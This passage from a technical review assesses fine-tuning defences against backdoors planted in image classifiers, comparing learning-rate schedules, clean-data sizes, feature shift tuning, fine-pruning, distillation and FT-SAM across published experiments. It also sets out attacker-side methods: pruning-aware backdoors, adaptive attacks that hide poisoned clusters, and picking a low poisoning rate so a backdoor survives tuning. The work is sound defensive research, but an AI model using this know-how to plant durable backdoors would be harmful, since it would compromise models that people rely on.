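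Across three attacks and two poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, the limits alone reduced average attack success to 18.65%, and tuning the head reduced it to 8.07%. Accuracy also fell sharply. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the Blended model's accuracy dropped from 93.69% to 83.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.43% to 50.56% on CIFAR-100.

The selection rule also makes the doubtful assumption that the images the model fits best are clean. A backdoored model is confident about poisoned images as well as clean ones, since it learned to give them the target label. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *BackdoorBench*, a standard benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, that in most cases the loss on poisoned examples falls faster during training than the loss on clean ones, though BadNets was an exception. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images with the target label, about as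 many as genuine members of the class, so the images that fit the target class best could well include poisoned ones. The PAD-FT results tables report accuracy and attack success but not how many of the selected images were poisoned.

The results show the risk of selecting too many images. Attack success for BadNets rose from 6.62% with 2,500 images to 10.96% with 4,000, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger selection included more poisoned images. Anyone who uses such a filter should keep the selection small and check the results for each class. A small set from a trusted source is preferable if the defender can get one.

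### Choosing the layers

The defender should train every layer. Linear probing, which trains only the last layer, takes less compute and is common with downloaded encoders, but it leaves the weights that respond to the trigger unchanged. In Sha and colleagues' BadEncoder test, an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 served as the base of a classifier for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Attack success was still 99.8% after training only the classifier on top of the frozen encoder, but fell to 12.7% after one epoch of training the encoder as well.

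Training only a new classifier on clean images does not change the frozen encoder, which still places triggered images close to the attacker's target image. The classifier therefore gives them the target image's label.

The one exception was an encoder trained on STL-10 and then applied to CIFAR-10, where attack success was 0.2% even with the encoder frozen. Sha and colleagues take this as a sign that BadEncoder does not work reliably on every pair of datasets. A single low attack success rate after linear probing is therefore weak evidence that linear probing removes backdoors, because the attack may never have carried over to the new task.

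Software can leave layers frozen without the user noticing, and clean accuracy may still look fine. The defender can check for this in a minute by passing the same few images through the feature extractor before and after tuning and comparing the vectors. If the vectors are identical, only the head has changed.

### Setting the learning rate

The learning rate had a larger effect than any other setting in these experiments. At a constant rate of 0.0001, attack success in the standalone tests stayed high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 the backdoors faded gradually over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one. The highest rate also reduced accuracy the most. Sha and colleagues state that plain fine-tuning used the same rate as the original training, but they give that rate as 0.001 in one place and treat it as 0.0001 in another, so it is unclear which rate produced the 97.8% for Blended.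 Both rates are low, so the figure is little evidence of how plain fine-tuning performs at a higher one.

Super-fine-tuning tries to get the removal that comes with a high rate and the accuracy that comes with a low one. It trains all layers with the ordinary loss and changes only the learning rate:

1. Start at a base rate of 0.0003.
2. Raise the rate in equal steps to a peak of 0.1, more than 300 times the base, and then return to the base.
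3. Repeat this cycle for about ten epochs.
4. Lower the peak to 0.001 and keep cycling between it and the base for the remaining epochs.

The learning-rate peaks change the weights substantially, and each return to the base rate lets performance on clean data recover. The last stage is meant to limit overfitting.

With the full clean training set, this schedule cut the success rate of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy at about 93.7%. It also sharply reduced the success rates of the other four attacks in the standalone tests. In the transfer tests, it brought the success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 down to 9.6% within three epochs, compared with 22.1% after 100 epochs of plain fine-tuning. For the Input-aware attack, it also gave higher accuracy than plain fine-tuning (93.7% vs. 89.8%).

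Plain fine-tuning for 100 epochs took 0.617 GPU-hours, about 37 minutes on one GPU of an Nvidia A100 server, and three epochs of super-fine-tuning took 0.089, a little over five minutes. These figures are not very consistent, since they imply 22 seconds per epoch for plain fine-tuning and 107 for super-fine-tuning, even though changing the learning rate adds almost no computation. Detecting and removing BadNets on CIFAR-100 took 0.997 GPU-hours with Neural Cleanse and 0.147 with super-fine-tuning. All of these runs used small networks and small images, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

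A learning rate that is too low is hard to notice because clean accuracy stays excellent. The model's accuracy on the fine-tuning data before the run gives a hint. Wu and colleagues tested two models with label-consistent backdoors on clean images before fine-tuning on them. The model whose backdoor largely survived fine-tuning had classified 99% of the images correctly, and the one whose backdoor faded had classified 92% correctly, though the two also differed in poisoning rate. If a suspect model already gets nearly every clean example right, a low learning rate will barely change it. A rate that is too high is easy to notice because clean accuracy falls and further training at a low rate doesn't restore it.

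### How much clean data the schedule needs

Few defenders have the full training set, so Sha and colleagues repeated the standalone tests with less data. With 20% of CIFAR-10 (10,000 images), super-fine-tuning still cut Blended to 4.4%. With 10% (5,000 images), Blended stayed at 95.4% and LF was also hard to remove.

With the smaller set, raising the first learning-rate peak from 0.1 to 0.3 made fine-tuning remove the backdoor again in almost all cases. On CIFAR-100, the Blended attack's success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, the higher peak reduced the Blended model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Sha and colleagues recommend a peak of 0.1 for users with enough data and 0.3 for those without.

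Halving the data from 20% to 10% seems too small a change to take the result from complete success to complete failure. The schedule itself may be partly responsible. Sha and colleagues used batches of 256 images and give 500 as the number of iterations, which seems to be the length of a learning-rate cycle. The full set gives about 196 steps per epoch, so ten epochs contain nearly four cycles. With 10% of the data, ten epochs contain only about

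$$10 \times \frac{5{,}000}{256} \approx 200 \text{ steps}.$$

If the researchers left both settings unchanged, the high-rate stage ended before the learning rate reached its peak. Setting a higher peak would then have helped by raising the rate the run actually reached. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened. A defender can avoid the problem by planning the schedule in steps instead of epochs and plotting the learning rate before training starts.

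Clean accuracy also falls more when there is less data for fine-tuning. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes, on models without a backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it, and none of this loss came from removing a backdoor. Some later methods aim to work with 1% of the training data or less (1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images).

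### Deciding when to stop

Without the trigger, the defender can track only clean accuracy during fine-tuning, which is a poor guide to whether the backdoor has been removed. The usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy can select one from before the weights had changed much, or even the original backdoored model.

A fixed plan is safer because, in the experiments of Sha and colleagues, fine-tuning removed the backdoors early, while the learning rate was high, and the later epochs restored accuracy. For the Input-aware attack in the transfer tests, accuracy rose from 79.8% after the first epoch to 93.7% after 100. The defender should therefore complete the high-rate stage regardless of accuracy, then continue at the low rate until accuracy on held-out images stops rising. If held-out accuracy is still rising at the end, the run was too short. If it falls while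 accuracy on the clean training set keeps improving, the model is memorising that set.

Extra epochs do not make up for a low learning rate. Plain fine-tuning in the BadNets transfer test reached about 20% after 20 epochs and was at 22.1% after 100, so the last 80 epochs made little difference. Min and colleagues warn that purification tends to stop before the weights have moved far enough, and at a low learning rate the weights may hardly move however long the run.

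### Measuring clean accuracy

Part of the clean set has to stay out of training so that it can serve as a test. How large that part must be depends on how small a loss matters. If $p$ is the model's accuracy and $n$ the number of held-out images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 92% accuracy on 500 images, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the measured accuracy can easily be off by two points in either direction. It helps to run the old and new models on the same images and count only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new model gets 20 images wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong, the net loss is 2 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{30}/500$, or 1.1 points. With two separate samples of 500, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points. It also helps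 to break the errors down by class, because accuracy on a class with few examples in the clean set can fall sharply while the average hardly changes.

Clean accuracy sometimes rises after fine-tuning because the model was undertrained, so a gain is not a sign of success. *TARE* reports this problem in BackdoorBench's models for three attacks, including WaNet and Input-aware. Their training schedule should lower the learning rate, but the first reduction is due at epoch 100, when training ends. Fine-tuning then completes the training. To confirm this, Xu and colleagues trained matching models with almost no poison and no working backdoor. Plain fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the WaNet match by 1.99 points, but lowered it slightly when they corrected the schedule. A purchased model that improves under fine-tuning may therefore simply have been undertrained by its vendor.

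The same comparison separates the accuracy lost to removing the backdoor from the accuracy lost to fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of BadNets models by 1.01 points and that of their clean matches by only 0.13. Few buyers could train a clean match, since anyone with the data and recipe to do so could use that model instead.

Published attack success rates also need care. Sha and colleagues report three different rates for BadNets on CIFAR-10 after their defence (6.9%, 7.3% and 0.9%). The 0.9% figure is consistent with a count that excludes images of the target class, and by that count the other two would mean that part of the backdoor survived. Readers should take the result from the paper's plots and tables rather than its running text.

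### A side effect on privacy

Fine-tuning trains a model repeatedly on the clean set, which may be confidential. Sha and colleagues expected this to make membership inference easier. In this attack, an outsider queries the model and tries to tell from its answers whether a particular example was in the training data. On a BadNets model for CIFAR-10, the attack was right 61.8% of the time before super-fine-tuning and 56.9% after, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results were similar in almost all cases with other attacks and datasets, and the researchers suggest that their schedule reduces overfitting.

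This result is reassuring for a user who fine-tunes on the original training set, as the experiment did. It may not hold for, say, a hospital that fine-tunes for 100 epochs on a few hundred patient images the model had never seen, because a small set is easier to memorise and the experiment did not test one.

### What later tests of plain fine-tuning found

The 2024 edition of *BackdoorBench* tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four kinds of network. Fine-tuning used 5% of the training data. Wu and colleagues found that most defences, including fine-tuning, deal easily with BadNets, but the 2017 Blended attack still resists most of them. Results were clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. Attack success after fine-tuning was highest at intermediate poisoning rates.

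The benchmark also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly, because attack success can fall when the model simply gives a different wrong answer. The gap between the two measures was larger for datasets with more classes. In a traffic-sign reader, it matters a lot whether the model labels a triggered stop sign correctly or mistakes it for yet another sign.

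In *TARE*, from October 2026, Xu and colleagues repeated the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests with several training runs per attack, and counted a backdoor as removed if attack success was 5% or less. At a poisoning rate of 10%, plain fine-tuning removed BadNets in all 11 runs. They also tested Blended, LF, a reflection attack and FTrojanNN, which alters an image's frequency components. Against these four attacks, plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a method that uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher succeeded in a combined total of one out of 69 attempts. The contrast between BadNets and Blended that Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 was evidently not due to chance in a single training run.

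Even the BadNets result depended on the training set-up. When the researchers trained the BadNets models with the schedule that never lowers the learning rate, the same three methods succeeded in 15 of 33 attempts, down from 33 of 33. On a second set-up, with a slightly different network and a poisoning rate of 5%, plain fine-tuning removed BadNets in one run of eight and left an average attack success rate of 37%. A buyer usually doesn't know the vendor's learning-rate schedule or the poisoning rate.

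Fine-tuning has been tested less outside classification. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) put backdoors into models that predict where a person will look in an image and for how long. With 10% of the training data poisoned, fine-tuning kept the models useful but left attack success at 47% to 56% for a backdoor that misdirects the predicted gaze, and at 70% to 92% for one that lengthens the predicted viewing time.

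## Low poisoning rates and features that cannot be separated

Most of the tests described so far used a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%, which means thousands of altered images in a training set the size of CIFAR-10. An attacker who can only slip files into a public dataset may manage far fewer. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that backdoors learned from fewer examples are often harder to remove with plain fine-tuning.

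### Fine-tuning at poisoning rates from 20% to 0.5%

The researchers put BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent backdoors into ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The label-consistent attack cannot exceed 10%, because it alters only images of the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. The clean set was 2% of the training data, or 1,000 images, which the backdoored models had not seen. The researchers compared plain fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03 with linear probing at 0.3 to 0.7, and focused on results with a clean accuracy of about 92%.

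At poisoning rates of 10% and above, both methods worked. Linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5% for every attack and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points, doing better than plain fine-tuning on both measures. At 5% and below, both methods failed, except that the label-consistent attack was still removable at 5%. At 1%, the BadNets backdoor succeeded 99.83% of the time after plain fine-tuning and 100% after linear probing. Higher learning rates worked slightly better against Blended but reduced clean accuracy too much. The pattern was the same with two larger networks and with German traffic signs.

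Some attacks are weaker with fewer poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SSBA succeeded only 50.20% of the time before any defence, so the drop to 12.69% after plain fine-tuning is smaller than the final figure suggests. Zhu and colleagues also found that most of their attacks were weaker at 1%. But BadNets still succeeded every time at 0.5%, which is about 250 images.

### Where triggered images end up

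Min and colleagues attribute the failures to the position of triggered images in feature space, the space of vectors that the feature extractor passes to the classifier head. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two and is designed to keep close neighbours together. With a Blended backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. At 1%, they were mixed in with the target class, which Min and colleagues call entanglement.

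It is easy to see why entanglement would defeat linear probing. Let $\phi$ be the feature extractor and $w_k$ the head's weights for class $k$. For a triggered image $B(x)$ and a clean image $x'$ of the target class, the scores differ by at most

$$\big|w_k\cdot\phi(B(x)) - w_k\cdot\phi(x')\big| \le \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert\phi(B(x))-\phi(x')\rVert.$$

If the feature vectors of $x'$ and $B(x)$ are nearly the same, any head of ordinary size that confidently labels $x'$ correctly also puts $B(x)$ in the target class, whatever the learning rate. If the triggered images form their own cluster, the clean data do not determine the cluster's label, and a large change to the head can move it out of the target class. The same reasoning explains why linear probing fails against BadEncoder.

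The plots are weak evidence because they show only one attack at two poisoning rates, and t-SNE can mix groups that a flat boundary would separate in the full space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct check. It studies defences that search a training set for a cluster of poisoned examples. These defences assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples with the target label form separate groups in feature space. With only 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10, six standard attacks still produced separate groups. With the Blended attack reduced to 50 images, the strongest of the defences still found 84% of them. A low poisoning rate alone therefore does not remove the separation.

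BadNets fits the explanation worst. Qi and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher the further apart two groups are. BadNets had the highest score of the six attacks (0.47) and Blended the lowest (0.26). Yet BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate survived linear probing completely in the 2023 experiments. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison isn't exact. A separate cluster may still lie deep inside the region that the head assigns to the target class, and retraining the head could easily leave it there. The cluster's position relative to the head's boundaries probably matters more than whether a cluster exists.

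### Other explanations, and defences that behave differently

Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning works better at high poisoning rates, but they think this is because heavily poisoned models fit clean data less well. Their evidence comes from the two label-consistent models already mentioned. The one poisoned at 10% scored seven points lower on the clean set than the one poisoned at 5%, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' average activations much more.

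But at 10% this attack alters every training image of the target class, so poor recognition of that one class could explain the whole seven-point drop. Other attacks poison images from all classes and affect clean accuracy less. In the 2023 experiments, models with a Blended backdoor had a clean test accuracy of 95.13% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 94.36% at 10%. This 0.77-point difference seems unlikely to explain why fine-tuning fails at one rate and works at the other.

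Wu and colleagues found that defences that filter poisoned examples out of the training data usually get worse as the poisoning rate rises, probably because more poisoned examples slip through. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also reports that robustness across a range of defences falls at higher poisoning rates. On MNIST, several methods worked at rates of 0.5% to 5%, but attacks succeeded more often at 20%. The finding that fewer poisoned examples make a backdoor harder to remove therefore shouldn't be extended from fine-tuning on clean data to every defence.

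A buyer can't rule out a very low or a very high poisoning rate. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers focus on low rates because they assume the attacker controls only a small part of someone else's data. A malicious model builder can poison any share of the data, including all of it. The builder could also choose 1% so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

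The optimistic results of Sha and colleagues in 2022 are consistent with these findings because all their attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%. They did not test whether super-fine-tuning would remove a backdoor planted at 1%. Learning rates explain some of the remaining differences. Sha and colleagues' plain fine-tuning, with learning rates of 0.001 or less, left Blended almost untouched even at 10% poisoning, whereas Min and colleagues removed it with learning rates at least ten times as high. A backdoor planted at 10% is not always easy to remove, since Blended survived nearly every attempt at that rate in *TARE*.

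### Resetting the head

If the features of triggered images are mixed in with those of the target class, the feature extractor has to change. Training only the extractor under the old head did not change the features enough, and Min and colleagues suspect that the old head kept them from changing more. They therefore gave the head new random weights and tried two methods. FT-init trains the whole network. FE-tuning freezes the random head and trains only the feature extractor, which then has to change the features of every class to fit that head.

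The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. The averages also include the same four attacks at 0.5%.

| | No defence | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 21.04% | 5.58% |
| Label-consistent | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 89.86% | 64.97% |
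| Average ASR | 89.94% | 90.91% | 74.36% | 52.60% | 15.11% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.68% | 94.35% | 92.61% | 93.64% | 91.81% |

Freezing the reset head works much better than training it along with the rest of the network (FT-init), as the toy model with a shared weight predicted. FT-init is also erratic. It lowered the attack success rate of BadNets to 16.72% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only to 79.32% at 0.5%.

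FE-tuning lowered accuracy by almost three points and still left the label-consistent backdoor working most of the time at a 1% poisoning rate. It did much worse on traffic signs, where the attack success rate averaged 43.87% over several attacks and poisoning rates. Attack success rates there rose again with both methods as training went on, so a defender who trains for longer could undo part of the benefit.

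### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues propose, resets the head and trains the whole network, but adds a penalty that keeps the new head from returning to the old one. With $w$ for all the weights of the head, $w^{\text{ori}}$ for their original values and $\theta$ for the weights of the feature extractor, it solves

$$\min_{\theta,w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(w^{\top}\phi_\theta(x),\,y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle
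\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert w\rVert_2 = \lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2.$$

The expectation is the ordinary loss on the clean set. The inner product $\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ multiplies each new weight by the corresponding old one and sums the products, so it is large when the heads point in the same direction. Ideally the penalty would act on the features of triggered images, but the defender has none. Min and colleagues use the old head as a substitute, because its weights reflect the features the backdoored model learned.

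Without the constraint on the norm, training could lower the penalty without limit by making $w$ longer and longer in the direction opposite to $w^{\text{ori}}$. With the norm fixed at $C = \lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2$, the penalty becomes

$$\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle = \alpha C^2\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two heads, and only the direction of the new head matters.

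A reset head is already nearly at right angles to the old one. The last layer of a ResNet-18 for ten classes has 5,120 weights, apart from the biases, and the cosine between two random vectors of that dimension is typically about 0.01. The penalty matters during the training that follows, because its gradient with respect to $w$ is $\alpha w^{\text{ori}}$, which stays the same size however small the clean loss becomes. FST therefore keeps pushing the head away from its old direction when the gradients of plain fine-tuning would have almost vanished. The penalty does not act directly on the feature extractor, which has to adapt through the ordinary loss.

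The procedure is short:

1. Save the original head and its norm, then give the head random weights. Keep the feature extractor as it is.
2. Take a batch from the clean set and compute the gradients of the ordinary loss for all weights. Add $\alpha w^{\text{ori}}$ to the gradient of the head.
3. Update all the weights.
4. Rescale the head to its original norm and take the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues trained for 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9, batches of 128 images and $\alpha = 0.2$. With 1,000 clean images, this is about 80 steps. For Tiny ImageNet, they started from a large pretrained transformer, lowered both the learning rate and $\alpha$ to 0.001, and trained for 15 epochs on 5% of the data.

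The next table gives attack success and then clean accuracy, averaged over six or seven attacks on the smaller datasets and three on Tiny ImageNet, all at poisoning rates of 5% or less.

| Dataset | No defence | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.81% / 94.06% | 43.90% / 93.43% | 11.75% / 91.50% | 0.52% / 93.07% |
| Traffic signs | 82.13% / 97.40% | 67.04% / 97.29% | 43.87% / 95.19% | 0.41% / 96.17% |
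| Tiny ImageNet | 95.41% / 85.22% | 1.90% / 80.38% | 0.01% / 71.51% | 0.19% / 79.67% |

FST removed the backdoors almost completely on all three datasets, though accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by more than five points. FT-init, which lacks FST's $\alpha$-weighted penalty, did almost as well on that dataset, so the advantage of FST depends on the model and the data. On CIFAR-10 the penalty was essential. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.1, the success rates of BadNets and Blended fell below 5%, and higher values changed little.

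Attack success also stayed below 2% overall when Min and colleagues cut the clean set to 50 images, or five per class. If the batch size and number of epochs stayed the same, that run had only ten steps. This makes FST attractive to a defender with little data, but so few images may not be enough to restore accuracy on a harder task.

Some of the attack success rates are suspiciously low. The rate for BadNets ended between 0.00% and 0.02%, whereas a clean model with 93% accuracy would have a rate of about 0.8% if its mistakes were spread evenly. The purified model may have learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present instead of ignoring the trigger, in which case the extractor would still respond to it. This is only weak evidence, because errors are rarely spread evenly. In a later test, Min and colleagues (2024) took models purified with FST and briefly retrained them on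 a small set that included triggered images, which brought the average attack success rate back to about 85%.

### Attacks that hide the cluster

Qi and colleagues also designed attacks to break the assumption of latent separability. They arranged the poisoned data so that the trigger alone did not always decide the label, which forced the network to combine it with ordinary image content. Silhouette scores fell to about 0.1, and the strongest cluster-based defence found at most 7% of the poisoned examples. A linear boundary fitted with knowledge of which examples were poisoned still partly separated them from the clean ones.

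If entanglement protects a backdoor from fine-tuning, these attacks should be especially hard to remove. Min and colleagues tested FST on Adaptive-Blend, the version built on the Blended attack. The attack's success rate fell from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.43% to 0.68% on traffic signs. Adaptive-Blend was also no harder to remove than ordinary Blended with the simpler methods. On CIFAR-10, FT-init left Adaptive-Blend at 48.67% and ordinary Blended, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, at 49.80%. The attack that hides its cluster best was therefore not the hardest to remove, which is another reason to doubt that entanglement fully explains why backdoors survive fine-tuning.

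The t-SNE plots after FST show the triggered images clearly separated from the target class, and Min and colleagues count this as support for their explanation. However, any method that stopped the model from putting triggered images in the target class would probably produce a similar plot. The tests of FST against Adaptive-Blend are also less demanding than they seem, because Qi and colleagues designed the attack to escape detection in the training data. An attacker who expects FST would target the tuning process instead.

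### Later tests of feature shift tuning

FST's problems first appeared on VGG19, an older image network whose classifier has several linear layers. The method failed when Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last of these layers. Applying it to all of them reduced average attack success to 6.18%, but the Adaptive-Blend attack still succeeded 45.44% of the time. A defender should therefore check how many linear layers the classifier has before using FST.

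*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024; the first author is a different Min) retested FST with 1% of the clean data and a poisoning rate of 10% for nearly all attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, the average attack success rate over 12 attacks was 11.44%. The rate was only 0.16% for BadNets, but 32.49% for LF and 51.70% for TrojanNN. On VGG19 the average was 46.18%, and the rate for Blended was 96.12%. In the 2023 experiments, backdoors were easy to remove at this poisoning rate, so tuning can fail even when the poisoning rate is not low.

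The loss of accuracy was even larger on datasets with many classes. With the ResNet variant, FST lowered clean accuracy by an average of 18.70 points on CIFAR-100 and 26.53 points on Tiny ImageNet. A 1% clean set contains only five images per class on either dataset, and a randomly reset head has to learn all 100 or 200 classes from them. The 2023 experiments used 5% of the data and a pretrained transformer, which probably explains their much smaller loss.

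Min, Pham and Sun tested FST as a rival to their own method. They adjusted their own method's learning rate and penalty to the network and dataset, but ran FST from its published code. If they penalised only the last layer of VGG19 when running FST, that alone could explain much of its failure on that network. A defender who runs the published code would still face the same problem. The paper's timings confirm that FST is fast. It took 24 seconds on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, compared with 798 seconds for fine-pruning.

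*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) tested FST using a clean set 2% the size of the poisoned dataset. FST reduced the success rate of every earlier attack tested to single digits, but the paper's new attack kept a success rate of 31% to 100%, depending on the dataset and poisoning rate.

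## When plain fine-tuning is not enough: stronger tuning methods

Feature shift tuning is ordinary fine-tuning with an added penalty on the classifier head. Other methods remove neurons before fine-tuning, train the model to match a teacher, change the optimiser, deliberately damage the model before repairing it, or reconstruct the trigger and train against it. A defender whose first attempt failed can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), so they have to choose among these methods mainly from published tests.

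The most useful comparison is from a 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues, which also introduced their method, FT-SAM. They planted ten backdoors in a variant of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave each tuning method the same 5% of clean training data. Plain fine-tuning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 38.81%, and the Blended, LF and SSBA backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time. The ASR excludes images of the target class, so a clean model would score about 1% or less.

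### Removing neurons before tuning

Liu and colleagues thought fine-tuning alone insufficient because gradient descent on clean data doesn't change neurons that only triggered inputs activate. Their fine-pruning method removes such neurons first:

1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neurons one after another, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
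3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as four points.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean set.

Pruning was tested on a face recogniser, a speech recogniser and a traffic-sign detector. The backdoors remained effective until pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's neurons, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. Pruning without fine-tuning reduced attack success to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

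An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. The attacker first trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons, and trains the rest on poisoned data, so the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, with lower biases that keep them inactive. Pruning this network removes only these inactive neurons. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23% before pruning had any effect on this backdoor. Fine-tuning works better here because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor. The table gives attack success for both kinds of attack.

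| System | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning was at least as good as fine-tuning in every row, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The remaining 28.8% on traffic signs probably comes mostly from a surviving backdoor, because the clean network in the BadNets experiments scored only about 9% on the same measure.

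Fine-pruning did less well in the 2023 comparison, with an average ASR of 21.72%. It reduced the ASR of the Blended attack to 8.32%, but left the label-consistent attack at 78.72% and TrojanNN at 67.73%. Plain fine-tuning did better on the latter two, with ASRs of 10.76% and 35.50%.

Zhu and colleagues also measured eight of these models after pruning but before fine-tuning. Accuracy had fallen by 9 to 12 points, yet seven of the eight backdoors still worked at least 97% of the time. The inactive neurons evidently did not carry the backdoor in these networks, which contradicts the original explanation for why fine-pruning works. Pruning may have helped against Blended simply by damaging the network, because a damaged network makes more errors on clean data, so fine-tuning changes its weights more.

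### Copying a fine-tuned teacher

Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the suspect model:

1. Fine-tune one copy on the clean set. This copy is the teacher.
2. Train the other copy, the student, on the same clean set. The loss combines the ordinary classification loss with a penalty for differences between the two models' attention maps, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly.
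3. Keep the student and discard the teacher.

The penalty gives the student something to learn even when it already classifies every clean image correctly. But the teacher comes from plain fine-tuning, so the student copies a model that still contains any backdoor plain fine-tuning failed to remove. The 2023 results mostly fit this. After NAD, the ASR was still 75.47% for LF, 70.77% for SSBA and 55.04% for Blended, all of which were also hard to remove with plain fine-tuning. NAD did much better on Input-aware, with an ASR of 10.43% compared with 65.85% for plain fine-tuning, so the student can lose a backdoor that the teacher still has. NAD's average ASR was 23.69%.

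NAD also needs a fairly large clean set. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 models with a TrojanNet backdoor, an attack that attaches a small trigger-recognising network to the victim model. They measured what they call fidelity, which is clean accuracy minus ASR after the defence, divided by clean accuracy before it. On CIFAR-10, NAD's fidelity was 81.24% with a clean set 10% the size of the training data, 56.35% with 1% and 18.61% with 0.1%.

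The recent evidence is worse for both fine-pruning and teacher-based tuning, which almost never removed the harder backdoors in the *TARE* experiments of 2026.

### Changing the optimiser

Plain fine-tuning computes its gradients at the model's current weights, where the clean loss is already close to zero. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique for training models that generalise better, computes them at nearby weights where the loss is higher. FT-SAM applies it to fine-tuning by solving

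$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\; L(w+\epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the clean set, $\epsilon$ a temporary change to the weights, and $\rho$ a limit on its size. $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, so larger weights may change more. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$ on a batch of clean images.
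2. Compute the change that raises the loss most, to a first approximation:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\lVert T_w\,g\rVert_2}.$$

3. Compute the gradient on the same batch again, at $w+\epsilon$.
4. Apply this second gradient to the original weights: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon)$, with learning rate $\eta$.

Each step needs two gradient computations, so it takes about twice as long as a step of plain fine-tuning.

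The formula shows why the updates don't fade away as the clean loss shrinks. Dividing by $\lVert T_w g\rVert_2$ cancels the size of the gradient, so $\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2$ equals $\rho$ however small $g$ is, unless it is exactly zero. For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues set $\rho = 2$. Spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, that would change each weight by

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.06\%.$$

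The change is small, but it goes in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so fine-tuning has an error to correct again.

The change to a single weight $w_i$ is proportional to $w_i^2 g_i$. With equal gradients, a weight that is twice as large moves four times as far. This suits backdoor removal because, in the models the researchers examined, the neurons with the largest weights also tended to react most to the trigger. FT-SAM reduced the weights overall, especially in these neurons, whereas plain fine-tuning hardly changed them. However, if a weight's gradient on clean data is zero, $w_i^2 g_i$ is also zero. FT-SAM therefore can't remove a backdoor stored in a weight that affects only inputs with the trigger, as in the toy model.

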